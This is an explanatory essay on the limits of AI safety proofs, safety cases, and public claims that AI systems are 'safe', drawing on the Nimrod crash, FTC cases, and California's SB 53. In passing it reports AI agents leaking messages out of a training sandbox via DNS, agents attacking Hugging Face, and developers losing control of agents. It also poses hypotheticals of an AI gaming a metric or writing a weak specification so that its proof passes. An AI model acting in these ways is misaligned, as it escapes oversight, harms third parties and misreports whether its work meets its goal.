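For a self-driving car, the world model would cover the roads, the weather and other drivers, and the specification would be a ranked set of driving rules. While the car drove, monitors would check that conditions still matched the model. If conditions stopped matching, the car would switch to a backup system with a simpler specification.

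Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a world model will sometimes be wrong. If the chance of an error is at most ε per step, a system with a proof of safety over n steps will actually meet its specification with a probability of at least:

(1 − ε)^n

If each step independently has a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of completing 10,000 steps without an error is only 37%. Raising it to 99% would require an error chance of about one in a million per step. A proof cannot establish that figure, so developers would have to estimate it by comparing the model with the world. By the rule of three, they would need about three million independent steps without an error to support it at 95% confidence.

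### Objections and replies

Critics doubt that anyone can build the first two components for the most serious dangers. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves call "harm" a vague term with controversial borderline cases. Developers could specify something measurable instead, but a capable system may satisfy the measure without preventing the harm. For instance, an AI meant to reduce hospital admissions could persuade sick people to stay at home.

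Biology is also extremely hard to model. A proof that a new DNA sequence is harmless would need a model of everything the sequence might do in a human body. In 2022 researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a bacterium with a deliberately minimal set of genes. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds likened demanding such guarantees to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

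Even with a perfect proof, users would need to know that it applied to the system they were using. Someone talking to a chatbot over the internet cannot inspect the computers running it, so they would have to trust the company or an inspector.

Bloomfield and Rushby object that the proposal covers only three of the eight steps of critical-systems engineering: describing the environment, writing safety requirements and verifying the system. They allow that the other five may be implicit, but these include hazard analysis, requirements validation and the assurance case, which they consider the most failure-prone. If a hazard is missing from the specification, verifying the system against that specification does not protect against it.

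Dalrymple and colleagues give several replies to the claim that the world is too complex to model. One is that a model can include a whole set of possible human behaviours, without predicting exactly which will occur, and the AI must then be safe under all of them. This could work for a self-driving car, which can leave enough room to stop if the driver ahead brakes at any moment. It's less promising for a chatbot, because people can use an answer in so many ways that perhaps the chatbot could meet the requirement only by not answering.

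They also argue that if an AI can plan reliably enough to threaten humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This inference is weak because an attacker needs only one working plan, whereas a guarantee has to cover every plan. A verifier may also be unable to use a world model encoded in a neural network's parameters.

The best defense of proofs based on a world model is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Critics can then attack a particular assumption, as they can with seL4. Advocates who make this argument concede that the guarantee is conditional on those assumptions.

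Some of the proposal's nearer-term targets avoid most of these difficulties. They include computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, AI chips with a remote off switch, and DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens. Proving that a synthesiser's software rejects every sequence on a list looks feasible, because the list supplies the specification. But someone could still make a dangerous sequence that was missing from the list.

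Research on general world models is still far from what the proposal needs. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn models that a verifier can analyse, and cites methods for measuring how much a learned model simplifies its environment. These methods are a step towards estimating ε, but the general system has not yet been built. Yu's survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that accurate predictions do not make a world model safe. Errors in sensing, memory or planning can still lead to unsafe decisions, and may persist when the model updates.

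### When AI writes the proofs

Verifiers have advanced much faster. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve (The New York Times, *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*, 2026). The refutation came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). The result had both a machine check and the kind of human reworking that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought program proofs would never get.

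Many researchers had proved that other problems were hard if the hypothesis was true. Those proofs are still valid, but because the hypothesis is false, they no longer give any reason to think the problems are hard.

Proofs that take less work could greatly improve ordinary software. Klein and colleagues needed about 20 person-years, including work on their tools, to verify roughly 8,700 lines of C. If AI can do similar work in days, developers could also verify much of the start-up code, device drivers and connecting code that earlier projects had to assume was correct. Most of the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found were in connecting code.

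A proof of correctness reduces the overall risk less when the specification is more likely to miss a serious harm. Suppose a program has a 20% chance of violating its specification and, independently, the specification has a 10% chance of missing a serious harm. The chance of at least one of these problems is 28%, and a perfect proof reduces it to 10%. For a general-purpose chatbot, the chance that the specification misses a serious harm might be 50%. The same proof would then reduce the combined chance only from 60% to 50%.

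The Exponential Time Hypothesis can be stated in one sentence, and specialists agree on what it means, so they can check that the Lean version states it correctly. Nobody has a comparable definition of harm. Antithesis' *finding bugs in raft implementations* similarly argues that formal specifications of ordinary software are rarely complete, and that code depends on the assumptions of whoever wrote it, whether a person or a language model. Antithesis has an interest in saying this because it sells testing tools, but the bugs found in verified systems support the claim.

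AI may help with specifications too. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using it to criticise drafts and to find cases where two candidate specifications conflict, so that people can decide which is right. This seems useful, but letting one system write both the specification and the proof is risky. An AI asked for a verified sorting program could specify only that the output must be in order, then prove that its program complies. A program that always returns an empty list would meet that specification. Any programmer would spot that omission, but reviewers could easily miss a similar one in a 50-page definition of harm.

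For now, AI developers can probably gain most from proofs about guards, access controls and the systems that isolate a model during training, because people can state fairly precisely what these must do. Even then, the specification needs scrutiny. If OpenAI had proved that its training environment communicated only with approved services, but DNS had been one of those services, the proof would not have stopped the agent that got messages out through DNS in September.

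## The harm done by claims that a system is safe

Proofs and test results hold only under certain conditions, which people often drop when they shorten the result to one word. VIPER's promoters did this with the word "proof", and AI developers are more likely to do it with "safe".

ISO/IEC advise people who draft standards not to use "safe" or "safety" as a descriptive adjective when it adds no useful information, because readers may take it "as an assurance of freedom from risk". They recommend naming the objective instead, so a "safety helmet" becomes a "protective helmet" and a "safe floor-covering" becomes a "slip resistant" one. The new names also imply narrower protection, since people wouldn't expect a slip-resistant floor to resist fire. An AI developer could similarly replace "safe model" with "model that refuses requests for help with growing dangerous pathogens", which a customer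 can test.

ISO/IEC describe "safe" as meaning protected from recognised hazards that are likely to cause harm. A company can correctly call a product safe in this sense before anyone has recognised its worst hazard. This matters more for AI than for helmets because people are still discovering what AI systems can do.

### Users check less

A product's name can change what people think they may do with it. In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety published a survey of about 2,000 American drivers, who were given the names of driver-assistance systems but not told who made them or what they did. For Tesla's "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel. No more than 33% thought so for any other name, even though Super Cruise, one of the other systems, was designed for hands-free driving on some roads and Autopilot was not. Tesla's manual told drivers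 to keep their hands on the wheel, but the name could suggest otherwise. The survey measured beliefs, so it doesn't show how many people actually took their hands off the wheel.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulator. They told all the students that the gauges were always right, and gave some of them an automated aid that they described as very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to mention a problem, the students who had it noticed the problem 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, most students did it anyway. Warning students that the aid could fail was not enough to keep them checking the gauges.

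Experts do better, but by less than one might hope. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
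| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The table somewhat exaggerates the harm, because good suggestions probably raised the figures in the first column while bad ones lowered those in the second. The most experienced group also had only five radiologists. Still, a drop from 82% to 46% among specialists is hard to explain unless many of them deferred to the suggestion.

Checking less is often sensible, and nobody would buy a system that needed as much checking as the work it replaced. But users can cut back so far that more mistakes get through, even when the system has improved. Suppose a system makes mistakes in 5% of cases and users catch 90% of them, so mistakes get through in 0.5% of cases. The developer then cuts the error rate to 1% and advertises the system as safe, and users now catch only 40% of mistakes. Mistakes now get through in 0.6% of cases, although the system makes one-fifth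 as many. If the developer had changed only the advertisement, the figure would have risen to 3%.

None of these studies tested the word "safe" on users of a current AI model. Their results make it likely that a strong claim leads users to check less, but they don't establish how much less.

### Nimrod: a safety case that assumed safety

In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people aboard. Its safety case had taken nearly four years to produce and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

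Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He concluded that a careful safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the accident. He attributed this failure to a widespread assumption among the people involved that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years (quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*). They treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm what they already believed.

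The Nimrod's 30-year record was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. The original design placed a duct carrying very hot air close to the fuel tanks. Engineers added to that system around 1979 and made mid-air refuelling a permanent feature in 1989, so part of the record came from aircraft without the combination of features that Haddon-Cave blamed for the fire. All the aircraft were also getting older. The same objection applies when AI developers cite an earlier model's clean record as evidence that its successor is safe.

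BAE Systems, the manufacturer, wrote the safety case. Haddon-Cave found that the company had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", and had not made this clear to its customer, a team in the Ministry of Defence. The team signed off the safety case without reading the company's reports carefully, and QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed it off without reading them or otherwise checking the work.

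So the developer stopped looking for faults, and the people who should have questioned it stopped doing so. Each gave the others a reason to relax. An official who sees an independent adviser's signature will assume that somebody has read the document, and a manufacturer whose customer asks no questions has little reason to finish analysing the hazards. Haddon-Cave also blamed years of budget cuts and reorganisation in the ministry, though cuts are easier to make when everyone thinks the aircraft is safe.

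Haddon-Cave (2017) later described the result as "a culture of 'paper safety' at the expense of real safety". The failings he listed included obscure language, routine outsourcing, too little input from the people who flew the aircraft, and audits that examined only process. His inquiry had recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases" to focus attention on the fact that they "are about managing risk, not assuming safety" (quoted in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, 2025). The new name would not have made anyone read the reports, but it might have made it easier to notice when a report listed no risks.

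### Confirmation bias and the defence of safety cases

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, uses "safety case" only for an argument for why a system is safe. She objects that people who set out to make such an argument suffer from confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. An engineer trying to show that a system is safe can stop as soon as the argument looks convincing. Hazard analysis has the opposite aim of finding out how the system could kill somebody, so the engineer has not succeeded until there is something to report.

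Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, accepts much of this. He reports research showing that it is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias.

Defenders of safety cases have answered some of Leveson's criticisms better than others. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject criticisms that assume companies write safety cases only at the end of development, but they call the risk of confirmation bias credible. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a mailing-list reply to Leveson, an engineer reports seeing companies present the same cases for the same equipment to civil aviation authorities and to safety-case regulators, and noticing no systematic bias. That is one person's impression, and a bias that everyone shares would be hard to notice. Still, companies seeking approval under detailed rules also want to pass,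 so it is unclear why they would be less biased than companies writing safety cases.

Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, questions this "bold statement". The comparison is weak evidence either way, since an industry may have safety cases because it was already dangerous. Britain, for example, imposed them on offshore platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988.

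Her point about bias still holds, but it seems to me more a reason to change who reads safety cases than to abandon them. A written argument gives critics something definite to attack. Outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming case, for example, found counterexamples to one of its premises. But this only works if there are critics who want to find faults. The Nimrod's safety case was also a written argument, and its official readers barely looked at it.

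### Claims that regulators have challenged

American regulators have acted against several companies for exaggerated claims about AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition for home security, and Workado, which sells a detector of AI-written text. Texas investigated Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' records in hospitals.

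| Company | Claim | Evidence behind it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntelliVision | "Zero gender or racial bias"; training on millions of faces | None adequate for the bias claim, the FTC alleged; images of about 100,000 people | No claims about accuracy or bias without competent and reliable testing |
| Workado | 98% accuracy | A model tuned for academic writing; about 53% accuracy in tests on other text | No claims about effectiveness without reliable evidence, which it must keep; notices to customers |
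| Pieces Technologies | Fewer than one "severe hallucination" per 100,000 | The company's own metrics, which Texas called "likely inaccurate" | No payment; duties to disclose limitations and explain its metrics |

All three cases ended in settlements, so no court ruled on the claims. Pieces denied any wrongdoing, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*.

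No amount of testing could have supported IntelliVision's claim of "zero" bias. Testing can show that the difference in error rates between groups is probably below some figure, but not that there is no difference. Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC* reports that results from NIST, the US standards agency, also undermined the company's claims.

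Workado's mistake was about context. Its detector may have worked well on essays, but customers were submitting marketing copy. Someone who checked 1,000 such texts would have expected 20 errors but got about 470. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) required future evidence to be sufficient in "quantity, quality, and timeliness". Workado would also have to describe that evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. Together, these requirements come close to a very small assurance case.

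The error rate Pieces claimed is the most instructive figure for frontier developers because it is so low. By the rule of three, supporting that claim at 95% confidence would have required about 300,000 summaries without a severe error, all checked against the patients' records by someone competent. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* reports that the settlement requires Pieces to explain its metrics clearly or have a third party substantiate them. The HIPAA Journal adds that at least four major Texas hospitals were feeding the software patient data in real time.

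Regulators could challenge these claims because they were specific. If Workado had called its detector "trusted" instead of 98% accurate, a test showing 53% accuracy would not have contradicted it so plainly. This kind of enforcement therefore works best against claims that are easiest to check, and it gives a cautious company some reason to prefer vague ones.

### California's ban on misleading statements

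California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) forbids developers of frontier models to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

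The ban exempts a statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. Good faith alone is not a defence. Anthropic's February rating of "very low" for known biological and chemical weapons shows how the exception might work. The company later raised the rating because classifiers had not been running for some contractors. Nothing suggests bad faith. Whether the rating was reasonable would depend on what checks a careful developer makes before relying on a safeguard, and no court has settled that question.

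Legislators added the exception late and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. The new maximum is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that takes in more than $500 million, so reputation probably matters more than the fine.

The first prominent accusation came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI said that the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", as Fortune (2026) reported. The ban is harder to enforce when a framework is ambiguous, because it is difficult to show that the company broke its promises.

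Outsiders also need to find out when a statement is false. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticizes the law for having no way to verify that companies keep their commitments. Employees can help, because the law protects those who report large developers' misleading statements about their frameworks. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counts this protection among the law's successes. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) argues that California still has to build much of the capacity to check what companies tell it.

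OpenAI's assurances faced a serious test in July 2026, when agents running on its experimental models attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. According to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state said the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting an incident. Late amendments to the law had narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

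On November 16 California sued OpenAI under the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by describing its monitoring as robust and its test environments as secure. By the state's account, the attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face got in touch. The state also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI responded that it was working on the problem and that the case targets something "every major AI lab" faces, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). The court has yet to rule on the allegations. If other laboratories do have the same problem, OpenAI may not have been unusually careless,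 but its assurances could still have been inaccurate.

### What auditors promise

Accountants have spent decades trying to say how sure they are without promising too much. Under international standards they offer two levels of assurance:

| Level | Work | Form of the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable assurance | Extensive testing, as in a full audit | Positive: the accounts give a fair picture |
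| Limited assurance | Mostly questions and analysis, as in a review | Negative: nothing has come to the accountant's attention that suggests otherwise |

Neither reasonable nor limited assurance is a guarantee. The standard audit report describes reasonable assurance as "a high level of assurance, but … not a guarantee" that an audit will always find a serious misstatement. Limited assurance is substantially weaker, and its double-negative wording is meant to show that. An AI evaluator who spent six weeks on a narrow question could sensibly word their conclusion the same way, provided they also explained where they had looked.

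Many people expect an audit to do far more than check whether a company's accounts are fair. The "expectation gap" is accountants' term for the difference between what people expect of auditors and what auditors deliver. When the accountancy body ACCA surveyed 11,000 people in 11 countries for *Closing the expectation gap in audit* (2019), 70% said that audits should evolve to prevent company failures.

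Explaining the limits in the report itself may not help much. In Germany in 2012, Anna Gold, Ulfert Gronewold and Christiane Pott gave people either the auditor's opinion alone or a full audit report with the standard explanations of what auditors and managers are responsible for. The explanations did not narrow the gap between how auditors and users of the report saw the auditor's responsibilities. An AI assessor who adds a paragraph of caveats to a favourable finding should not expect it to do much more.

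Unreasonable public expectations only partly explain the gap between what people expect of auditors and what auditors provide. In a 1993 study of New Zealand, Brenda Porter attributed 34% of the gap to such expectations, 16% to auditors failing to do what the rules already required, and half to duties that people could reasonably expect of auditors but the rules did not impose. If AI assessors find that the public expects more than they provide, they should consider whether those expectations are reasonable.

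### Saying too little

A developer can avoid every danger described so far by promising nothing. The disclaimer "AI can make mistakes, so check important information" is true, but it leaves the checking to the user, who may have bought the system because they couldn't do the work themselves. It may also shift the blame to the user. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal heard the case of Jake Moffatt, who had relied on incorrect advice about bereavement fares from Air Canada's chatbot. Air Canada pointed out that the correct policy was elsewhere on its website, and argued in effect that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected both arguments and saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another.

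Warnings also lose their value when everyone issues them. Since the 1980s, California has required businesses to warn people about exposure to chemicals that cause cancer or birth defects. A missing warning could lead to a lawsuit while an unnecessary one cost almost nothing, so businesses put up signs in car parks, hotels and coffee shops. Visitors could learn very little from them. In 2018 the state began requiring most warnings to name at least one chemical. Blanket disclaimers on AI products have the same weakness. Experiments on AI advice found that such disclaimers can reduce reliance without making people better at judging which answers to accept.

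SB 53 penalizes false statements about catastrophic risk, which might encourage developers to say less about it. Commenters debated this possibility in a discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. One of them thought the penalty was still worthwhile as long as developers had to say something sufficiently detailed. The law requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results when they release a new frontier model, so they cannot stay completely silent, though they can still make the summaries bland.

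The harm done by excessive caution is easy to overlook because people rarely investigate what happens when a product goes unused. Bendectin, a drug for nausea in pregnancy, is a rare case where the harm is visible. Its manufacturer withdrew it in 1983 because of lawsuits claiming that it caused birth defects, although the evidence did not support the claim. American women then had no approved drug for the condition until 2013, when regulators approved the same combination of ingredients under another name.

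AI systems can be refused for the same reason. Waymo could not have guaranteed the safety of its first driverless trips, but its cars have since been in far fewer serious-injury crashes than it estimates human drivers would have had. A regulator who insisted on a guarantee would have prevented the trips and, if Waymo's estimate is right, allowed most of the avoided crashes to happen. Before the first trip, however, the regulator had no such record, and a company with a worse system might have asked for permission with equal confidence. At that point the regulator could have asked for a claim limited to certain streets and conditions, with the evidence for it and the name of someone who would answer for it if it proved false.
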